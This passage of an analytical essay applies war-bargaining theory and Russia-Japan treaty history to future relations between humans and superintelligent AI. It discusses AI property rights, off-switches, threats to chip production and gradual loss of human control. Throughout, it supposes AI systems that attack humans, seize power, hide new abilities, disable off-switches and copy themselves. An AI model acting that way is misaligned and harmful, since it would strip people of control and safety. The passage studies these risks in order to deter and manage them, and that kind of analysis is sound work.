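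Enforcement looks harder than collection. Beijing did not know how much its provinces collected, and a tax office that depended on AI to audit AI companies could have the same problem. Kulveit and colleagues also expect those companies to use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. A country that insisted on human control would risk losing business to countries that did not, so governments would have to agree on common rules.

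*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts like this one for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. The objection is reasonable because a war, a financial crisis or a new law could interrupt a process that takes decades. But an interruption would help only if people used it to restore human control, and by then they might be too dependent on AI to want to.

Assadi's view of property implies a different objection, that humans could live on rents and dividends as retired people do. But retired people rely on a state to protect their savings, and they can vote to keep that protection. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such a state would keep serving people it did not need. They make a good case that the danger is real but don't show that it is inevitable, and they admit that nobody has a plausible plan for preventing it.

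### What could take the place of a victory

In Fearon's account, a war can change the terms by correcting one side's mistake about the other's strength, as when Russia underestimated Japan. Superintelligent AI might not make that mistake about humans. It could read most of what they have written about their armies, economies and past wars, and could probably predict how they would fight. If it already knew what humans could do, a show of strength would not change its estimate of them.

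Humans would know much less about the AI than it would know about them. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems a general right to privacy because a system could use it to hide new abilities, which would make a compromise harder to find. The AI might be uncertain mainly about human resolve, such as whether people would carry out a threat that also hurt them.

Humans might not need a victory. Japan had some leverage over Britain in 1894 simply because the old treaty would have been hard to enforce, and humans could have similar leverage if they controlled the electricity and chips that AI needs. That leverage would last until AI could run power stations and chip factories without human help. Offering AI legal recognition would probably give humans less leverage, because recognition matters only to a system that needs human courts to protect its contracts and property.

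Salib and Goldstein suggest two ways to ensure that AI systems would lose a lot by attacking humans. One is an off-switch for dangerous AI, which would help even if it worked only some of the time. The other is a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency.

Bargaining arithmetic like that used for Russia and Japan shows how much this could matter. If p is the AI's chance of winning a war and d is the share of the disputed value that the war would destroy, humans can keep up to 1 − p(1 − d) of that value before an attack becomes worthwhile for the AI. The first row uses Salib and Goldstein's example, and the other figures are invented.

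| Situation | AI's chance of winning | Value destroyed | Most that humans could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| Far stronger AI | 99% | 2% | 3% |
| The same AI, with an off-switch that works one time in ten | 89% | 2% | 13% |
| The same AI, with the off-switch and a threat to chip production | 89% | 40% | 47% |

In the last row humans would still almost certainly lose a war, but they could keep nearly half of what was in dispute.

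The threat has to be believable. Salib and Goldstein think losing the newest AI chips might do people only modest harm, because most ordinary computing uses other hardware. That would stop being true once hospitals, tax offices and power grids depended on advanced AI. A government that had handed most of its work to AI could hardly make a believable threat to switch it off. An automatic system for carrying out the threat could also go off by mistake, and a superintelligent AI might find a way to disable it first.

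Building up human strength could also provoke an attack. By Powell's inequality, if a war would destroy 2 per cent of the disputed value, the stronger side gains by attacking to prevent a rise of just over 2 percentage points in the weaker side's chance of winning. If the war would destroy 40 per cent, the rise would have to be more than about 67 points. Human enhancement would therefore be much safer if humans could already ensure that a war would destroy much of the disputed value.

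Selecting or editing embryos would give an AI about twenty years' notice. It could ignore a programme too slow to matter, but one that looked likely to work would give it a reason to act before the children grew up. A slower programme would provoke the AI less, but humans would still need to offer something it wanted, and it would have to believe that they would keep their word once they were stronger.

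### Settling terms while AI is weak

Humans are still the stronger side, so they could try to settle terms now. Salib and Goldstein favour granting AI systems contract and property rights before they become dangerous, partly as evidence that humans intend to trade. Humans could take everything a weak system produces, so giving up a share is more convincing than a promise. In return, AI systems would have legal duties, such as disclosing how they used their computing power and not improving themselves without human oversight. They would have no right to copy themselves freely.

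A reader of *AI rights for human safety*, an online post introducing the article, asked whether capable AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. One of the authors answered that this depends partly on whether humans still have an advantage in producing some things. Salib and Goldstein accept that a moderately powerful system could use its rights to become overwhelmingly powerful, but they think the rights would still reduce the danger on balance, because in their model such a system would otherwise attack almost at once. If humans could control it in other ways, perhaps by Drexler's methods, the case for giving it property would be much weaker.

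They also think that granting rights too early carries little risk, since humans would unite to override those rights if AI systems tried to seize power. But the easier it is for humans to take the rights back in an emergency, the less the offer proves about human intentions, and the less reason AI systems have to rely on it.

There may also be no AI system to bargain with yet. Assadi would give property rights only to systems whose goals stay consistent across different situations, and he doesn't think models like Claude Opus 4.5 qualify. The time between the first system with stable goals and the first one too strong to need a deal could be short. Before either exists, humans can take steps that don't require any AI's agreement, such as building off-switches, keeping control of chip factories and making sure different developers' systems check one another.

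In any early bargain, humans would be the stronger side, as Britain was with Japan in 1858. Terms that heavily favour humans could be replaced as AI grew stronger, as Japan's treaties were, so the most durable terms would be those that a much stronger AI would still prefer to a fight. New AI systems would also have to accept what earlier ones had agreed. The Meiji government inherited the shogun's treaties in 1868 because the treaty powers could enforce them. A superintelligent AI would be bound by its predecessors' promises only if humans or other AI systems could still enforce those promises.
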